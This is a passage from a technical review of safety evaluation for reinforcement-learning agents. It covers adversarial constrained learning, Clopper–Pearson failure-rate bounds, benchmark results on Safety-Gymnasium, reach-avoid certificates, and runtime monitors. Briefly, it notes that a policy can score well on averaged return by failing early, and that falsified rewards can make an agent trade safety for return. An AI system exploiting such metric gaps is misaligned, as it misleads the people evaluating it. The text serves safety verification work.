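Li and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities stay the same from one episode to the next. But in traffic or a busy warehouse, people react to what the agent does. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) models these reactions as an adversary whose action, together with the agent's, determines the next state. The agent has to earn a high return and meet a safety requirement against the worst such adversary.

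The usual Lagrangian method doesn't work here, because the adversary that reduces the return most may not be the one that threatens safety most. Ganguly and colleagues instead subtract a large, fixed penalty λ for each unit by which the agent falls short of the safety requirement. Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, learns a model of the environment and estimates the model's uncertainty. It chooses the agent's policy using optimistic predictions and the adversary's policy using pessimistic ones.

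They prove that the total safety violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, if the environment is smooth and easy enough to learn and the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. The average violation per episode therefore falls towards 0, and very safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones in this average. The total may still keep growing, so the result is weaker than a guarantee of no violations. The bound on the total also grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If each step doubles it, going from ten steps to twenty multiplies it by about 1,000.

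In tests on CartPole, the cost was the cart's distance from the centre, and the total cost was limited to 30. RHC-UCRL stayed below the limit and approached the maximum return of 500. A version without the constraint kept exceeding the limit after about 1,000 episodes. RHC-UCRL also stayed within the limit when it had to keep a pendulum upright. These tests measured total cost, so they don't show how often the pole fell.

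The theorem assumes that the agent knows the reward and safety functions exactly, so the adversary can change what happens but can't falsify the reward or safety values the agent receives. A false reward is more dangerous here than in the method of Li and colleagues, because the agent weighs the penalty for exceeding the cost limit against its return. With λ = 30, the value used for CartPole, a false bonus of 1 per step over 500 steps outweighs the penalty for exceeding the limit by 16.

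## Testing whether a trained policy reaches the goal and avoids the hazard

Once training ends and the policy is fixed, the reward no longer affects what the agent does, so an engineer can run the policy and record what happens without looking at the reward. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as failed if the agent misses the goal or breaks a safety limit, so an agent that waits forever fails every episode. If the limit forbids any hazard entry and each episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, the goal probability is 1 minus the failure rate, and the hazard probability is at most the failure rate.

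Average return is a poor substitute for counting how often a policy reaches the goal and avoids the hazard. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) tested policies that balance a pole on a cart under disturbances. When the disturbances were strong and sustained, the SAC algorithm scored higher than the other algorithms because it dropped the pole early and Glossop's averaging method favoured short runs.

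Evaluators have to record goals reached and hazards hit using a source other than the training reward, because a reward sensor that breaks in a collision would miss that collision.

### Bounding the failure rate

Suppose k of N independent episodes fail. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ. At any higher rate, so few failures would be even less likely. The bound therefore falls below the true rate with probability at most δ. With no failures, the bound p satisfies (1 − p)^N = δ, which gives

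p = 1 − δ^(1/N)

Forty-five episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy's failure rate is below 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 episodes without a failure. A policy that always takes the fork's short route would avoid the hazard in all 45 episodes only 0.9% of the time.

Each failure raises the number of episodes needed to certify a policy. According to GS and colleagues, certifying a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 77 episodes with one failure, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred. The usual margin of error, based on the normal distribution, is unreliable when failures are rare. With no failures its width is 0, so a single successful episode would appear to prove that the policy never fails. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that a Clopper–Pearson bound has at least the stated confidence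 for every sample size and every true rate. The bound is slightly conservative because the number of failures must be a whole number.

The tester has to choose N, the number of episodes, in advance. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes while certification still looks feasible, but checking the bound repeatedly weakens it. Suppose a policy fails in exactly 5% of episodes, and the tester stops and passes it at 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with at most one, 105 with at most two, or 132 with at most three. Each check alone has a 10% chance of wrongly passing the policy, but the chance that at least one check wrongly passes it is about 20%.

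Time limits affect estimates of the goal and hazard probabilities differently. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, when success can only accumulate over time, a lower bound from shortened episodes also holds for endless ones. Counting unfinished episodes as failures therefore gives a conservative estimate of the goal probability. Counting them as safe can underestimate the hazard probability, because an agent still moving at the time limit may enter the hazard later.

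### Twelve policies under test

GS and colleagues tested policies on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots with separate reward and cost signals. In SafetyPointGoal and SafetyCarGoal, a robot has to reach a goal among hazards. In SafetyAntVelocity, a four-legged robot has to run without going too fast.

They trained one policy per task with each of four algorithms. PPO and the similar TRPO ignore the cost, while their Lagrangian versions add a learned penalty for it. Each policy ran for 10,000 episodes in each test setting. An episode broke the safety limit if its total cost exceeded 100, and a policy passed if the upper bound on its overall failure rate was at most 5%. The table gives the results, in percent, without added noise.

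| Task | Algorithm | Failed the task | Broke the safety limit | Failed overall | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO | 15.6 | 97.5 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| Ant | TRPO | 1.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Ant | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Car | PPO | 0 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 20.4 |
| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1 | 3.7 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| Car | TRPO | 0 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 20.6 |
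| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Point | PPO | 0 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Point | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Point | TRPO | 0 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 13.1 |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

Only two of the twelve policies passed. In SafetyPointGoal, PPO always reached the goal, so it would have passed a test of the task alone, but it broke the safety limit in 10.6% of episodes. PPO-Lagrangian would have passed a test of safety alone but did not reach the goal reliably enough.

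The bounds are stricter than a single test would need because each policy was tested in nine noise settings. GS and colleagues divide the permitted 10% error equally among the nine, so that all nine bounds hold simultaneously with 90% confidence. TRPO-Lagrangian failed in SafetyCarGoal because of this division. Its upper bound would otherwise have been about 4.9%, low enough to pass. The same policy passed in some settings with action noise and failed in others, as expected from chance so close to the threshold.

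They also give lower bounds on average return, but these are useless here. TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 21.7 in SafetyPointGoal, while the bound guarantees only −278. The bound is this loose because it has to allow for the whole range of possible returns, which their figures imply is about 20,000, whereas a bound on the probability of failure only has to allow for two outcomes per episode.

### Noise and the choice of safety limit

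These results did not hold when the policy's observations contained random noise. The next table shows failure rates, in percent, for the policy that had passed, TRPO-Lagrangian in SafetyPointGoal.

| Disturbance of observations | Missed the goal | Broke the safety limit | Failed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Uniform, level 0.05 | 18.2 | 8.2 | 25.2 |
| Uniform, level 0.10 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 48.3 |
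| Gaussian, level 0.05 | 31.0 | 11.2 | 38.9 |
| Gaussian, level 0.10 | 62.0 | 15.2 | 67.4 |
| Bounded attack, level 0.06 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The bounded attack did less damage than random noise, so passing it is weak evidence that a policy can withstand the worst possible disturbance. Action noise had little effect in this task, but Gaussian action noise at level 0.05 raised the failure rate of the ant robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian from 0.8% to 13.1%.

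The ant results also show why a test has to count goals and hazards together. With Gaussian observation noise at level 0.05, the PPO policy went from breaking the speed limit in 97.5% of episodes to never breaking it, presumably because the robot could no longer run. A test of safety alone would have given the policy a perfect score, even though it failed the task in 85.7% of episodes.

The pass rates also depend on a generous safety limit. GS and colleagues trained the Lagrangian policies with an average cost limit of 25 but allowed a cost of 100 in each test episode. In SafetyPointGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 29, above its training limit. The bounded attack barely affected this policy, but lowering the test limit to 25 raises the average upper bound across the attack's nine settings from 3.3% to 47.5%. Even the stricter limit allows some contact with hazards, so none of these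 safety rates measures the probability of ever entering a hazard.

GS and colleagues used one random seed per algorithm. Their 10,000 episodes measure each policy precisely, but the comparison between algorithms relies on a single training run for each task.

### Testing the training process as well as the policy

CORE-RL perturbs observations, actions and the environment's dynamics, but not the training reward. A reward perturbation affects the policy during training, so tests that disturb a finished policy can't measure its effect. A certificate for one policy doesn't cover the next training run, because a different reward error may produce a different policy.

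Suppose the sensor at the fork flips the sign of the hazard penalty at a rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5 for each training run. At C = 5, an agent that trains for long enough takes the short route if the rate exceeds about 0.41, which happens in 17% of runs. A tester who trains one policy will probably get one that takes the long route. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, the tester can certify with 95% confidence that this policy fails in less than 0.03% of episodes, but the next training run still has a 17% chance of producing a policy with a hazard probability of 0.1.

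To cover reward errors, the tester has to repeat the training:

1. List the reward errors that could occur, with a probability for each. The models of reward noise described earlier are one source.
2. Draw an error at random and train a new policy on the altered reward, with a new random seed.
3. Run that policy for a fixed number of new episodes, using reliable records of goals and hazards, and accept it if its failure bound is low enough.
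4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to the number of rejected runs.

If 20 out of 20 runs are acceptable, up to 14% of all such runs could still be unacceptable, at 95% confidence. Reducing this limit to 5% requires 59 runs, all acceptable, and reducing it to 1% requires 299. This takes a lot of computation when each run takes days, and testing each policy for longer doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

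The test in step 3 can also accept a bad policy by chance. If this happens with probability at most β, the limit on the share of bad runs becomes 0.139/(1 − β). With 45 episodes per run and no failures allowed, β is about 0.1 and the limit is 15.5%. With 90 episodes, β is about 0.01 and the limit is 14.1%. Even if no policy fails during the 90-episode tests, the limit on the probability that an episode from a new training run fails is 0.141 + 0.859 × 0.05, or about 18%.

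This guarantee covers only errors drawn from the list. If the list leaves out a sensor that breaks in collisions, no number of runs will show how that fault affects the policy. The tester should therefore also train separate policies for known severe faults, such as a missing hazard penalty or a false reward for waiting. The percentages also don't apply to deliberate tampering, because an attacker doesn't pick errors at random.

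### Mathematical certificates for a fixed policy

An engineer who has a model of the environment can sometimes prove a limit on the failure rate without running any episodes. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduce a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a function V that gives every state a number of at least 0. To prove a goal probability of at least p, it has to meet three more conditions:

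1. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
2. V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every hazard state.
3. Outside the goal, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step.

V must rise from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − p) for an episode to enter the hazard. Because V falls on average, a standard inequality limits the probability of this to 1 − p. An episode also can't stay below that level forever without reaching the goal, because V would have to keep falling by ε on average but can't go below 0. The agent therefore reaches the goal before the hazard with probability at least p. If the goal is final, the probability of ever entering the hazard is at most 1 − p.

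The short route at the fork has such a certificate for p = 0.89. Let V be 1 at the fork, 0.95 in the middle of the route, 0 at the goal and 9.1 at the hazard. From the middle, the expected next value of V is 0.1 × 9.1 = 0.91, so V falls by 0.05 at the first step and by 0.04 on average at the second. The same construction works for any p below the true goal probability of 0.9. Discounting doesn't weaken this certificate as it did the earlier one, which guaranteed only 0.722 for this route. A policy that waits forever has no certificate, because V can't fall while the agent stays where it is.

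These conditions don't involve the reward, so a valid certificate holds no matter how wrong the training reward was. Checking them requires a known model of the dynamics, including the probability distribution of random disturbances. It also requires access to the policy's network, so they can't be checked for a policy that a vendor offers only as an online service.

Žikelić and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as V. A verifier checks slightly stricter conditions on a grid of states. If these hold, the original conditions also hold at the states in between, because there are limits on how quickly the networks and the dynamics can change. When a check fails, the learner adjusts V, and usually the policy too, and the verifier checks again. On three small control tasks, the method certified goal probabilities of 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%.

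When Žikelić and colleagues kept briefly trained policies fixed, certification failed on all three tasks. When the learner could also change the policy, it certified success probabilities of 96.7% and 80.9% on two tasks but still failed on the third, the inverted pendulum. A policy that fails certification isn't necessarily unsafe, but the engineer may end up with a certificate for a repaired policy instead of the original. Repair can undo some of the damage from a faulty reward, though the pendulum result suggests that it needs a reasonable policy to start from.

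Certifying a high probability requires a steep V. For 99.9999%, V has to rise from at most 1 at the start to at least a million at the hazard, which requires a very fine grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of V instead, which has to rise only to about 13.8. With this change and tighter bounds on how quickly the networks' outputs can change, the method certified 99.9999% on four tasks with two state variables, in under three minutes on average. Testing would need about three million episodes without a failure to support the same figure at 95% confidence.

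The number of state variables remains the main obstacle. With 1,000 grid points per variable, two variables need a million points and four need a trillion. The ant robot in CORE-RL has more than twenty variables. Badings and colleagues refine the grid only where necessary, yet with four variables they certified 99.99% for only five of ten random seeds. They also adjust the policy during the search, so their results don't show how often the method could certify a policy that has to stay unchanged.

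Later work extends the certificates to systems that change continuously in time. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) covers reaching a region and remaining there, and *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) learns the controller and its certificate together. Both methods still need a model of the system. Akshay and colleagues provide goal-reaching certificates that don't need a model, but they leave reach-avoid tasks to future work.

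### Rare hazards and changed environments

Certifying with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below some small value p takes about 3/p test episodes without a failure. Suppose a warehouse vehicle makes 1,000 trips a day. A certified collision rate below 0.1% still permits almost one collision a day. Certifying fewer than one a year would take about 1.1 million trips without a collision. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem with harmful outputs. When a test finds none, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of harmful outputs starts at 0, so the test can't distinguish a harmless model from one that rarely produces harm.

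A bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. GS and colleagues show this by changing the layout in SafetyCarGoal. After a change they call mild, the PPO policy still reached every goal, but it broke the safety limit in 90.9% of episodes, up from 19.5%. For TRPO-Lagrangian, the overall failure rate rose from 4.6% to 18.9%. A supposedly hard change affected both policies less, so the tester can't assume that a policy that performs well after a large change will also do so after a small one.

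Certificates have the same weakness when the real environment differs from the model. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how to recover reach-avoid guarantees after such a change. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the deployed system and raising an alarm when V no longer falls as the certificate requires.

The monitor works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets at each step that V will fall by less than the certificate requires. While the certificate holds, no betting strategy can make money on average, so the probability of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. If the alarm is set at 20 units, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. The same kind of test would allow results to be checked after every episode without weakening the guarantee.

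In one example from Giacobbe and colleagues, a robot moves towards its target on an average of three steps in four and slips back on the other. V is its distance from the target. Suppose the monitor multiplies its money by 1.375 after each slip and by 0.875 after each forward step. At the expected slip rate, the average multiplier is 1. If the ground becomes slippery and the robot slips half the time, the money typically grows by nearly 10% per step and reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

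This limit covers false alarms but not missed changes. The monitor needs several observations to distinguish a real change from bad luck, and any of them may be a collision. If the hazard probability on the fork's short route rose from 0.1 to 0.5, most of the evidence would be trips that had already ended in the hazard.
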